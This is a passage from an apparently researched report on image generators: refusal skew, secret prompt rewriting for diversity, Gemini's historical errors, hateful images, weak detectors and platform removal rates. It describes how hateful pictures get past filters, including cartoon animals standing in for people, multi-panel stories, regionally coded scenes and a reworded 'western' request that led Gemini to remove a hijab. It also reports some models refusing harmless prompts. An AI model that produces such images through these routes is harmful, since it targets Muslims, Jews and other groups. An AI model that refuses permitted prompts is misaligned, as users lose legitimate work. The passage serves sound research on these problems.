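Filters can also skew what users see by refusing prompts about some places more often than others. Besides its high refusal rate for political prompts about China, DALL-E 3 refused 66 percent of those about Taiwan in Chinese, 52 percent of those about Ukraine in Ukrainian, and half of those about Russia in Russian. These rates were far higher than for English-speaking places. Taiwan is a democracy, so authoritarian government alone does not explain the pattern. The refusals may have been triggered by places in the news for conflict or by the prompt language, but the test cannot separate these because the place and the language changed together.

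Urman and colleagues write that GPT-Image, too, disproportionately blocked political prompts about non-Western or authoritarian places, but their detailed results support this only weakly. GPT-Image refused at most 20 percent of prompts in its most affected areas, which also included immigration and policing, and the researchers describe no major skew there. Imagen 4 refused none of the test prompts, including the political ones about China and Taiwan.

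## Attempts to correct stereotyped images

Developers can try to correct stereotypes in the training data, in the prompt the image model receives, or during image generation. Users can also ask for diversity in their own prompts. Any of these methods can change who appears in the pictures, but getting the amount of change right has proved much harder, partly because people disagree about what the right amount is.

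### Rebalancing the training data

OpenAI discovered by accident that filtering training data can make an image generator more biased. Before training DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator, the company removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes the side effect in an earlier model. For the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on unfiltered pictures drew more men than women, while the version trained on filtered pictures drew almost only men. The filter had removed more pictures of women than of men, perhaps because the web pictures sexualized women more often or because the filter itself was biased. In the captions, the word "woman" became 14 percent less frequent, while "man" became 6 percent less frequent.

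OpenAI corrected the imbalance caused by filtering by giving some pictures more weight in training. In its example, a collection has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Two-thirds of the remaining pictures show cats, and counting each dog twice restores the balance. For real pictures, OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate the probability *p* that a picture came from the unfiltered collection rather than the filtered one, then gave the picture a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*). A picture with a *p* of 0.8 therefore counted four times. After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1 percent of their original values.

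But training on the original collection had produced mostly male chief executives, and OpenAI left that bias for later work. Developers could use the same calculation to target a different balance, such as equal numbers of men and women in every job. They would first have to choose the balance and label the people in hundreds of millions of pictures, and changing the balance later would require more training. Retraining only the text encoder, as in *LightFair*, takes less computation but still requires access to the model.

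### The hidden words in DALL-E 2

On July 18, 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL-E 2's pictures of people reflect the diversity of the world's population. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the technique applied to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In the company's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was applied. OpenAI did not publish the starting figure, so the share could have risen from 1 percent to 12 percent or from 8 percent to 96 percent.

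The announcement did not explain how the technique worked. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts how a Twitter user, Andy Baio, worked it out the same day with the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". DALL-E 2 drew people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding these words to some prompts. Because his prompt stopped mid-sentence, the image model drew the added words as the text of the sign.

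Offert and Phan object that OpenAI changed users' prompts instead of fixing the model. They are right that the model's associations stayed the same, so any prompt the rule missed would presumably produce the old results. But a user who typed "firefighter" had not asked for a white man either, and the added words replaced one unrequested detail with another. Keeping those words secret is harder to defend. The change may also have made DALL-E 2 less accurate. Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed, found that it followed his prompts less closely afterward, according to NBC News' *No quick fix*, and other testers suspected that the diversity technique was the cause.

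### Gemini's false history

Google made a more conspicuous mistake in February 2024. About three weeks after its Gemini app began generating pictures of people, users started sharing historically absurd examples, including Black and Asian people in Nazi-era German military uniforms. Google stopped the app from generating pictures of people while it worked on a better version.

Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably does not want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning failed to account for prompts that clearly should not produce a range, so some users got diversity that made no sense. Separately, the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless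 prompts.

Raghavan does not say whether the tuning consisted of extra training, hidden instructions or both. Either way, the system had to account for prompts that determine a person's race without mentioning it. "A German soldier in 1943" contains no racial term, so a rule that checked only for missing race and gender words, like the one OpenAI had announced, would treat it the same as "firefighter". To distinguish the two, a system has to apply some knowledge of history before adding anything.

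OpenAI later tested its own products for this error with prompts such as "the founding fathers". It reported in its 2025 addendum that the people pictured had the expected attributes 92 percent of the time with DALL-E 3 and 97 percent with GPT-4o's image generation. The error seems fairly easy to reduce once a developer looks for it, at least for famous cases. A less famous subject, such as a village council in 18th-century Java, would be a harder test.

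### Asking for diversity in the prompt

After the Gemini episode, Baum and Villasenor (2024) wrote in *Rendering misrepresentation* that it was not yet clear whether changing prompts would be enough. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, tested five generators on five occupations. They made ten pictures with a neutral prompt, such as "A CEO in an office", and ten with a version that explicitly asked for diversity, an instruction OpenAI had added to prompts in secret. At least two people labelled the apparent gender and race in each picture.

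These are the percentages for software engineers. The figures for race count only people labelled Asian, Black or white:

| Image generator | Women, neutral prompt | Women, diversity prompt | White, neutral prompt | White, diversity prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Imagen 4 | 0 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0 | 43 | 70 | 33 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Grok-2 Image | 0 | 100 | 90 | 0 |

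FLUX.1-dev came closest to a mixture, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white engineers. Grok-2 showed no women with the neutral prompt and no men with the diversity prompt. SDXL Turbo's teachers changed from all white to all Asian. The diversity prompt barely changed FLUX.1-dev's nurses, who were still all women and went from 90 to 83 percent white.

Ten pictures are too few to measure moderate changes. A generator that draws men and women equally often would produce a split of 7 to 3 or wider in about a third of batches of ten. But chance can't plausibly explain a change from no women to ten out of ten, so the overcorrections are real for these prompts.

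With neutral prompts, 60 to 100 percent of the people DALL-E 3 generated were Asian, depending on the job, whereas OpenAI found that 90 percent of the people in its own DALL-E 3 test were white. Different prompts and changes to the hidden prompt revision may each explain part of this difference. A "neutral" prompt may no longer be neutral when it reaches the image model, which makes it difficult to say what the request for diversity added.

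In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each prompt individually. They took 100 prompts about nationalities, jobs and adjectives (such as "rude" or "beautiful") and made 1,200 pictures with DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core. GPT-4o then answered a list of yes-or-no questions about stereotypes in the pictures. The list for jobs has nine questions, on topics such as gender, clothing, props and background. The *Social Stereotype Index* is the share of questions answered yes, so three yeses out of nine give a score of 0.33.

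GPT-4o also rewrote the prompts to avoid stereotypes. For example, it changed "A photo of a Bangladeshi person" to ask for a portrait of a confident, smartly dressed Bangladeshi in a city. In the published version of the study, Barve and colleagues report that the index fell by 58 percent for nationalities, 66 percent for jobs and 53 percent for adjectives with the new prompts.

Those are large reductions, but the rewriting changed the settings and clothes more than it changed the people. The musician was still a Black man with a guitar, now at a public concert. All the dietitians were still women, and all the furious people were still men. For "a photo of a felon", the score fell from 0.77 to 0.33, but the new pictures no longer had much to do with the prompt.

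The index also somewhat overstates how well the method works, because GPT-4o both wrote the new prompts and marked the results. Two of the researchers checked 90 sets of pictures and agreed with about 88 percent of GPT-4o's judgements, so the scores are not arbitrary. But because the index penalizes traditional dress, the score improves if every Bangladeshi is shown in a suit. Barve and colleagues acknowledge the loss of cultural detail and point out that a picture of a sushi chef in traditional clothing may simply be accurate.

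In interviews, seventeen US residents compared original and rewritten results 153 times. They chose the rewritten pictures 72 times and the originals 66 times, and had no clear preference in the other 15 comparisons. Many said they wanted diversity but picked the images that matched what they already had in mind. One participant expected a Bangladeshi person to have a beard and dark skin. Another accepted the first set of pictures of "a beautiful person", mostly light-skinned women, but preferred the more varied set after seeing it. With so few participants, the six-vote difference is too small to show a preference, and the study does not support the idea that users will reliably choose the less stereotyped picture.

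### Setting a target in advance

A vague request for diversity leaves the model to decide how much to change. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) have the user choose a target distribution before the model generates any images. The target can be equal shares, real statistics or the user's own figures. If the user wants statistics, GPT-4o searches for them and returns percentages with sources and a confidence score. For "doctor", their example gives 55.2 percent white, 19.7 percent Asian, 5.8 percent Black and 19.3 percent other.

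The system then splits the job into separate prompts. For 100 pictures of doctors, it would request about 55 white doctors, 20 Asian doctors, 6 Black doctors and 19 others. When GPT-4o finds no reliable statistics, as for "a smiling person", the system defaults to equal shares of the six Fitzpatrick skin types. Afterwards a program measures the skin tones in the pictures and compares them with the target, using

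alignment error = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)²,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of group *i* in the pictures and *q*ᵢ is its share in the target. With three groups (light, medium and dark) and a target of one-third each, a perfect match scores 0. A set with only light-skinned people scores (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)², or about 0.67.

Nizam and Davis tested 30 occupations on four older generators. In their main model, a version of Stable Diffusion adapted for realistic photographs, fewer than 2 percent of the people in high-status jobs had dark skin, compared with more than 48 percent in low-status jobs. Under the equal-shares setting, the figure for high-status jobs rose to 30 percent. The average error across all jobs fell from 0.129 to 0.030, and by more than two-thirds in each of the other three generators.

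Two of three existing correction methods tested on the same model made the pictures less balanced than no correction. EntiGen, which adds a phrase to the prompt, had an error of 0.378, and ITI-GEN, which learns its additions from reference photographs, had an error of 0.335. With EntiGen, 93 percent of the people shown in low-status jobs had dark skin. The third method, Fair Diffusion, which steers the picture during denoising, did very well for middle-status jobs but doubled the error for low-status ones, because it pushed towards darker skin where the model already drew mostly dark-skinned people.

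The researchers think that two of the methods overshot because of how people write captions. Captions often mention dark skin and seldom mention light skin, so a model learns to respond strongly to the first description and weakly to the second. Seshadri and colleagues found something similar about captions and gender. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the new method also uses the words "with light skin", and if they had so little effect, it should have failed for the low-status jobs too. Requesting each group in a separate prompt may work better than mentioning diversity in every prompt.

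The method is also of little use for a single picture. A publisher ordering 100 pictures of doctors can get the mix it asked for, but for someone who wants one picture, a target can only set the odds. Nizam and Davis also did not test whether the added descriptions changed other things, such as the clothes or the room. If asking for "a Black doctor" produced a shabbier clinic, the pictures would match the target for skin tone but still be stereotyped.

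### Which distribution to aim for

Google, OpenAI and Adobe agree that the picture should show the race or gender the prompt specifies. Raghavan gives the examples of "a Black teacher" and "a white veterinarian". The dispute is about what a generator should do when the user leaves these details out.

One approach is to show each group as often as it occurs in the real world. The argument is that viewers learn about doctors from pictures of doctors, and what they learn should be true. Few people would dispute that viewers learn from the pictures, but the case for accuracy is weaker, because an accurate share can result from injustice, and repeating it may help the injustice continue. Nizam and Davis met this problem with "a person suspected of a crime". They could have based a target on arrest records, but these partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest, so the researchers used equal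 shares of skin types instead.

Defenders of accuracy can reply that hiding an inequality also misleads people. If half of the chief executives pictured in a textbook were women, students might conclude that women had already reached equality in business. That is a good reason to match the real proportions in a chapter about the labour market, but a weak reason to do so on a careers poster.

Matching the world's population also produces odd results for everyday requests. More than a sixth of the world's people live in India, so a bakery in Oslo that wanted a picture of its customers would get Indians far more often than Norwegians. This suggests that generators should instead match the place the user has in mind, for which the user's location is an easy first guess. In slides, Adobe (2024) lists "customized debiasing strategies for different regions" among its methods. In an Adobe forum thread,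 *Bias in human images prompt* (2024), a community manager confirmed that Firefly, the company's image generator, takes account of the user's estimated location.

That thread began with a complaint from Singapore that Firefly defaulted to the local ethnicity and offered no multi-ethnic option. The user's location may have nothing to do with the subject of the picture, as when a teacher in Singapore prepares a lesson about Brazil. A local default can also leave out minorities, such as Singapore's large Malay and Indian populations. Adobe replied that users can override the default by describing the people they want. A developer could also base the default on the whole local population instead of only its majority.

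Both replies assume that the system guesses the place correctly and applies corrections. In April 2026, a customer in Canada complained that nine out of ten people in the generated images were Asian, even after the prompt mentioned Canada (defaultgkxdz8mmrrmz, 2026, *Your Firefly AI image generator is only generating images of Asian people*). The customer had also asked for no Asian people at all, which would not represent Canada either. One angry post is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows what a user experiences when a hidden default is wrong and the user's attempt to override it fails.

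Giving each group an equal share of the pictures requires no statistics or guesses about location. The premise is that no group has a better claim than another to be the default person. For gender, this gives a simple target, at least if an auditor counts only men and women. For race, the same premise gives different targets depending on the list of groups. White people would make up a third of the pictures with the three categories that Raza and colleagues used, but a seventh with the seven in OpenAI's 2025 test, where East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people together would make up three-sevenths.

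Every target, including one based on a census, requires a list of groups, as supporters of equal shares can point out. But a census limits the effect of the list, since splitting a group in two does not increase its total share. Equal shares also don't control how the generator draws the people it adds. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2025) found that Stable Diffusion made people of the same race look much alike, so drawing more of them could repeat the same stereotype more often.

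The remaining option is to follow the prompt and let the user choose, on the grounds that only the user knows what the picture is for. But when the prompt says only "a doctor", the generator still has to draw somebody, so the provider must choose a default. What users see also influences their choices. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports experiments with 2,994 US adults, who made fewer biased choices when fewer of the available pictures were stereotyped. Making them aware of the problem did not stop them from choosing stereotypes that seemed harmless.

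A product could make the choice more deliberate by showing its default and offering alternatives, much as Nizam and Davis's system records the target and its sources. Nizam and Davis warn that someone could use such a control to exclude a group. That risk is real, although users can already request a picture with only white people in it.

The most defensible rule seems to be to follow the prompt's explicit words first, then whatever its time and place imply, and to use a general default only for details that remain open. This would have prevented Gemini's error while still allowing variety among football players. Most users probably care more about the default avoiding shares close to zero or 100 percent than about whether it uses local or equal shares. A publisher that generates thousands of pictures would still need to choose between local and equal shares.

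### What the providers say they do

In its 2024 apology, Google promised images of a range of people but gave no target or measurements. Adobe staff were still telling users in August 2025 that Firefly used their location.

In 2022, OpenAI described the world's population as the target for its generated images, but it no longer did so in the more detailed addendum it published in March 2025. In the addendum, OpenAI says that no single balance is correct and warns that the results may not match the population of any particular region. The model should fill in missing details with a relevant range of possibilities, and OpenAI eventually wants to adapt that range to the user's location.

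For prompts about one person, such as "a doctor", 79 percent of the people GPT-4o drew were men, down from 86 percent for DALL-E 3. The white share fell from 90 to 67 percent and the Black share rose from zero to 19 percent, while the Southeast Asian share stayed at zero. OpenAI also made 20 pictures for each prompt, and the share of prompts that produced more than one gender rose from 35 to 46 percent. The company said it planned to add more diverse examples to later training.

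It is hard to tell whether that worked, because neither OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports the gender, race or skin tone of the people the models draw. The second card gives results for eight policy areas, including hate, violence and self-harm. All of these results come from prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, so the tests would not include a prompt for "a doctor".

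## How easily hateful images are made and how far they spread

Most of the stereotyped pictures described so far came from harmless prompts, but hateful images usually come from people who want them. A guardrail therefore has to detect what the user is trying to make, or at least what the finished picture means.

Laboratory tests show what image generators can produce, but not whether people use them that way. Researchers have to collect real posts to find that out and to learn what social media platforms leave online. They often cannot tell which product made the picture in a post.

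### What makes an image hateful

A *hateful image* is a picture that attacks or demeans people because of who they are. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* defines AI-generated content as hateful if it targets a protected group with negative stereotyping, dehumanization or incitement to harm, but also requires that someone spread it with the reasonably foreseeable effect of amplifying hostility towards that group. A social media platform can consider both the content and how people spread it, but a filter inside an image generator can check only the content because nobody has posted the picture yet.

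The condition about spreading hostility matters for historical propaganda. *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) used 30 hateful pictures from Wikimedia Commons, a free online image library. A racist caricature is demeaning wherever it appears, but a history article that reprints it with an explanation is not spreading hostility.

A prompt's wording is a poor guide to whether the picture will be hateful. A user can describe a degrading scene without a slur, and the picture will be just as degrading. Chu and colleagues therefore told their annotators to look for recognizable hateful cues in the picture itself. By that standard, the picture of the malnourished man in an Indian road could count as hateful, although its prompt was harmless. The standard seems right for deciding whether to show a picture, but not for deciding whether to punish the user.

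Two things that are harmless on their own, such as pork and a mosque, can be insulting when combined. The students who worked with Rastogi and colleagues submitted many such combinations, involving Hindu, Sikh and Muslim holy places.

They also flagged a Christian choir singing outside a mosque in Hyderabad, people wearing sandals in a temple, and a monitor lizard in a house, which one student considered a bad omen. These pictures are harder to call hateful, and the choir could even show neighbours getting along. A picture can break a religious rule or a custom without demeaning anyone, and a definition of hateful images that covered every such offence would exclude many pictures of ordinary life.

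Satire is hard to judge because a cartoon may repeat a hateful image to mock the people who believe it. The Center found AI-generated pictures of Muslims as snakes in skullcaps. If a cartoonist drew a politician admiring one of those pictures, the target would be the politician, but a filter could still detect the snakes. Labels do not help much. Posts that stayed up often carried disclaimers about satire or education, according to *AI-Generated Antisemitism* by CyberWell, a group that monitors antisemitism online. Asking whom the joke ridicules is more useful, though viewers will sometimes disagree about the answer.

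In the tests by Chu and colleagues, the first two annotators gave the same label to 96.0 percent of 13,124 generated pictures. Because they called about 95 percent of the pictures hateful, they would have agreed on roughly 91 percent by chance. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.56. Most of the disagreements concerned ambiguous details such as colours and clothing.

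### Removing a hijab

An edited image can be an attack even when it looks harmless. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) recounts that Julien Odoul, a French member of parliament from the far-right National Rally, posted an altered photograph of a real Muslim woman. The original showed her crossing a street in a hijab and a full-length dress. In the altered version, her hair and arms were bare, and the caption was "French liberty" in French. It is not known which software made the image, or whether Odoul altered it himself.

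The Guardian then asked four chatbots to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman, and published the results on October 1, 2026. ChatGPT and Grok removed it, though both refused to remove a woman's dress. Gemini refused at first, but uncovered the woman's hair when the newspaper asked for a more "western" look, even though some Western women wear hijabs. Claude cannot edit pictures, and said it would not make such an edit to a picture of a real woman even if it could.

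ChatGPT's explanation was that taking off a dress would expose the body, while taking off a hijab changes a head covering. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) concludes that these products base their refusals on exposed skin. ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a Catholic nun's habit, so a nudity rule that ignores religious dress explains the results better than a specific bias against Muslims. But a chatbot's explanation of its own refusal is weak evidence of how the product works, and a handful of requests cannot show how consistently it behaves.

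Whether such an edit is hateful depends on whose picture it is and how the editor uses it. A woman who has stopped wearing a hijab may want to remove it from an old photograph of herself. Odoul used a stranger's picture, apparently without her consent, to make a point about her religion, and could have foreseen that it would lead to hostility towards Muslims. That comes close to the Center's definition, even though the altered photograph on its own shows only a woman crossing a street.

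Some edits may not be deliberate. In Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes uploading photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot tools, 22 of which replaced the hijab with hair. If the removal was a side effect of making a professional portrait, it was stereotyped output rather than a hateful edit.

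### Why hate is harder to detect than nudity

A classifier can learn to recognize a naked body or a bleeding wound without knowing who the person is or where the picture will appear. But a hateful picture may contain only ordinary objects, which become insulting through how they relate to each other or to a history the viewer has to know.

Some commercial filters do not seem to check pictures for hate at all. Chu and colleagues ran the 30 pictures from Wikimedia Commons through OpenAI's Moderation API and Amazon Rekognition, two services that websites use to screen content. Neither flagged any of them, whereas OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5 flagged all 30. This suggests that the two services missed the pictures because their image categories leave out hate, as ShieldGemma 2's default categories do, and not because the task is hard.

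Even GPT-5.5 was worse at detecting hateful pictures when cartoon characters stood in for people. The Nazis used this technique in propaganda that drew Jews as rats and octopuses. GPT-5.5 detected 73.9 percent of 4,370 such pictures, Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 42.5 percent, and LlavaGuard, a model built to judge image safety, detected 28.0 percent. About a tenth of the pictures got past all five detectors in the test.

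The researchers suspect that detectors rely too much on human faces. In one matched pair, an older classifier called Q16 gave a caricature of a person a hate score of 0.734 and the same scene with a cat 0.342. They examined selected pairs, so this may not explain every error.

Their remedy was to have a model describe each picture, replace the animals in the description with people, and then judge the new description. In a separate test, this method detected 92.7 percent of the hateful pictures and wrongly flagged only 3 of 3,650 harmless ones. The harmless pictures showed everyday, positive or neutral scenes, so satire and history lessons would probably cause more false alarms.

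Other hateful meanings are obvious only in one part of the world. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,709 prompts for scenes that look ordinary to most people but have a documented harmful meaning in one of six regions. Native speakers confirmed the meanings. When the researchers tested a subset on five image generation systems, 96.3 percent passed both the text and image filters. The prompts also cover subjects such as fraud and self-harm, so this rate is not for hate alone. A separate set of filters blocked 78 percent of the prompts about privacy, whose wording tended to reveal the harm, but only 37 percent of those about religion.

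Jang and colleagues also had a language model rate how harmful each prompt was, from 0 to 10. The average was 7.74 when they gave the model information about the history and customs of the relevant region, and 6.92 without it. For prompts that would be harmful anywhere, the information made almost no difference. The gap of 0.82 is modest, but in both cases they gave the model the type of harm to look for, which an ordinary filter does not have.

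A hateful message may also be spread over several pictures. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a 1936 Nazi children's book. In one drawing, a prosperous couple consults a thin Jewish lawyer. In a later one, the couple is poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. Each drawing could pass as an ordinary scene, but together they portray Jews as getting rich by cheating their clients.

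Filters that judge pictures one at a time are badly suited to hateful stories told across several pictures. On 969 generated examples, the best specialized image-safety model detected 34.9 percent, even though the researchers had joined each story's pictures into one image. The best general-purpose model detected 67.5 percent. A monitor that read all of a user's prompts together caught 107 of 110 hateful stories and wrongly stopped 2 of 110 harmless ones. The test was demanding because the researchers had written each harmless story to resemble a hateful one.

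### What image generators produce

Qu and colleagues studied unsafe images and hateful memes from image generators in *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023). *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) reported that, on average, more than half of the images Stable Diffusion models made from its test prompts were harmful. Sexual content was the most common kind.

Some early models were less dangerous than they might have been because they failed to follow users' prompts. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reused prompts from Qu's study to compare two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five image generators built on language models. The researchers switched off the external safety filters and counted sexual, violent and political pictures as well as hateful ones. The five generators produced more unsafe pictures than the Stable Diffusion models. On 50 prompts from the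 internet forum 4chan, the two Stable Diffusion models returned garbled pictures 66 and 80 percent of the time, compared with at most 4.5 percent for the others. Harmless versions of the prompts produced garbled pictures about as often, so the garbling was not a hidden safeguard.

The newest test of commercial products is the one by Chu and colleagues, from November 2026. They described 35 hateful scenes from 4chan in words, with cartoon characters in place of people, and asked eight image generators to draw them. They also asked for edits of the 30 pictures from Wikimedia Commons, both as single requests and in conversations. Of 14,250 planned requests, 88.3 percent produced a hateful image. These are the percentages for four commercial systems:

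| Image generator | From a description | Single edit | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | 66.6 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash (Google) | 97.2 | 84.0 | 81.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 98.6 | 79.8 | 78.4 |
| Seedream 5.0 (ByteDance) | 98.7 | 87.3 | not tested |

GPT Image 2 was clearly the most restrictive model, but it still generated images for two-thirds of the scene descriptions. All of these images were hateful, so its safeguards either blocked a request completely or had no visible effect.

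All of the requests were based on 65 scenes and pictures, so the study is narrower than the number of requests suggests. Only one of the pictures used for editing targeted Muslims. The study tested the commercial models through developer interfaces, and the consumer apps may have additional filters. It did not include the same scenes with human characters, so the results do not show whether the cartoon characters made the generators more likely to produce the images.

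GPT Image 2 declined a third of the openly hateful scenes in one study, but in another it let through nearly all of the hateful picture stories whose individual pictures looked harmless. Leng and colleagues tested it and four other generators from OpenAI and Google on 55 such stories, for a total of 4,950 attempts. Failure rates were between 2.2 and 6.2 percent, even though a story counted as a failure if a single picture was missing. Of the stories that GPT Image 2 completed, 99.0 percent were hateful.

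Video generators have similar problems. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organization that campaigns against antisemitism, tried 50 hateful prompts on Google's Veo 3, OpenAI's Sora 1 and Sora 2, and Hedra's Character-3 (ADL, 2025). According to *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*, the tools made videos at least 40 percent of the time. Sora 2 refused the most prompts, at 60 percent. With only 50 prompts per tool, small differences between products would mean little.

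In all of these studies, researchers deliberately chose hateful prompts. A rate of 88 percent therefore applies when someone asks for such pictures on purpose, and does not show how many of the billions of pictures people generate each week are hateful.

### Tests in languages other than English

Chinese is the only language besides English with good evidence. In the study by Chu and colleagues, GPT Image 2 returned a picture for 77.3 percent of the Chinese descriptions but only 55.8 percent of the English ones. For the other seven generators, the rates in the two languages differed by at most 2.2 percentage points, but these generators returned pictures for almost every description in both languages, which left little room for a gap. GPT Image 2 may detect hate better in English. However, the researchers could not see its filters, and a technical error can also cause a missing picture.

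A low rate of hateful images in another language can also mean that the generator writes that language badly. Of the picture stories that GPT Image 1.5 completed, 99.0 percent were hateful in English and 66.1 percent in Chinese. Leng and colleagues found that the generator had garbled the Chinese lettering in signs and speech bubbles, which in some stories contained the insult. Its successor, GPT Image 2, could write Chinese properly, and its rate was about 99 percent in both languages. As image generators improve in other languages, some of this accidental protection will probably disappear.

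Both studies took their hateful material from 4chan, an English-language forum, and translated it, so neither tested insults that originated in Chinese. *CuRSE-Bench* covers insults from six regions, but all its prompts are in English and it leaves out Africa.

We found no test that measured how often current products draw hateful images from matching prompts in Hindi, Arabic, Swahili or Spanish. The closest evidence comes from a study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which students who could write in any language submitted 26,139 pairs of prompts and harmful pictures. In prompts containing Hausa or Yoruba, the most common harm was hate and harassment, usually directed at race or ethnicity. Religion was a more frequent target in Arabic, Hausa and Kannada (a language of southern India) than in the other languages. But the students submitted only the pictures they considered harmful, so the number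 of harmless results is unknown and no rate can be calculated for any language.

### How people use hateful images

The clearest public examples come from Grok, because users of the social network X can send it requests in public replies. RSN's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* reports that X influencers with hundreds of thousands of followers have used Grok's pictures to harass Muslim women. One verified account had more than 180,000 followers. Estadão's *Muçulmana processa X por montagens do Grok que removem hijab* reports that a Muslim writer has since sued X over edits that removed her hijab, some of which were sexual.

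The Center for the Study of Organized Hate made the largest collection described here, with 1,326 AI-generated images and videos targeting Muslims. These came from posts in Hindi and English by 297 accounts on X, Instagram and Facebook between May 2023 and May 2025. The main themes were conspiracy theories, dehumanization, the sexualization of Muslim women, and violence presented in an attractive style. In March 2025, for example, many posts copied the look of Studio Ghibli's animated films.

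The Center chose extremist accounts that regularly posted hateful content and had large followings. This is a sensible way to study how such accounts work, but it can't be used to estimate what share of Indian users, or of AI-generated pictures in India, are hateful.

The posts were rare until mid-2024 and then increased sharply. The Center thinks OpenAI probably contributed by adding DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT in September 2023. This is hard to confirm because the increase came about nine months later, and people can rarely tell from a picture which product made it. The increase also does not show that the accounts became more hateful, since without AI image generators they might have posted drawings or doctored photographs instead.

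The posts received 27.3 million "engagements", but 24.5 million of these were views, almost all on X. Instagram posts received the most likes, comments and shares, with 1.8 million, followed by X with about 770,000 and Facebook with 143,000. These totals without views are better for comparing the platforms, because the Center had hardly any view counts for Instagram and none for Facebook.

CyberWell collected 307 AI-generated posts from January 2025 to February 2026 and confirmed that each was antisemitic. Together they had more than 30 million views, an average of about 100,000 per post, although a few very popular posts may account for many of those views. Nearly all appeared from June 2025 onward. The most common theme, found in a third of the posts, was the stereotype that Jews are greedy or obsessed with money.

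CyberWell classified the posts using the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's working definition of antisemitism, which critics say can cover legitimate criticism of Israel. That dispute probably affects few of these posts, because three-quarters of them fell under the definition's example about stereotypes and conspiracy theories about Jews.

### What platforms remove

Platforms removed 63.5 percent of the posts in CyberWell's collection. TikTok removed 88.2 percent, Meta (Facebook and Instagram) 67 percent, YouTube 28.1 percent and X 20 percent. CyberWell points out that TikTok and Meta have more explicit rules about AI-generated content. It also warns that the overall rate is higher than usual, partly because the collection contains few posts from X and many violent posts, which platforms tend to police more strictly than other hate speech. The posts left online mostly used coded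 language, humour or stereotypes.

The Indian figures are far lower. The platforms received reports about 187 of the posts in the Center's collection and had removed one, on X, by the time the Center finished writing. The removal rate for such content could be higher than one in 187, because the collection might miss posts that the platforms removed before the Center found them.

Part of the difference comes from TikTok, which removed the most in CyberWell's collection and does not appear in the Center's because India banned it in 2020. But Meta, which appears in both, removed two-thirds of the antisemitic posts and, by the Center's account, none of the reported anti-Muslim ones. Weaker moderation in Hindi could be one reason. The two collections also differ in how violent the posts were, when they appeared, and possibly who reported them, so the comparison cannot show how much language mattered.

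A platform with a high removal rate can still be slow to remove posts. CyberWell found that posts glorifying or inciting violence often gained hundreds of thousands or millions of views before they disappeared. Chu and colleagues cite an AI-generated picture mocking Black women that reached 3.9 million views on TikTok before TikTok took it down, even though TikTok had the highest removal rate in CyberWell's collection.

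## Why hate speech filters built on English miss hate in other languages

A hate speech filter can miss a post because it doesn't recognise the words, which is a failure of language. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) found that a filter with a long list of Hindi insults flagged none of their Hindi test sentences. The list was in Devanagari, Hindi's usual script, while the sentences were in Latin letters, as much informal Hindi online is. In a failure of context, the filter recognises the words but not their hateful meaning. For example, "shuttlecock" is an ordinary English word, but some people in India use it as an insult for Muslim women who wear a burka.

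Translating missed posts into English is a rough way to tell these failures apart. If a filter misses a Swahili post but catches an accurate English translation, the language was the problem. If it misses both, it probably lacks knowledge about Kenya or Tanzania that a translation does not supply.

Most of the evidence comes from written social media posts. In *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) point out that platforms check many pictures and videos through captions, subtitles and transcripts, so the evidence matters for those too. They interviewed 22 researchers and practitioners about detecting harmful content, mainly in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic (the Arabic of North Africa) and Quechua, an Indigenous language of the Andes. The interviews show how errors arise, but not how common they are.

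### Detection in real posts

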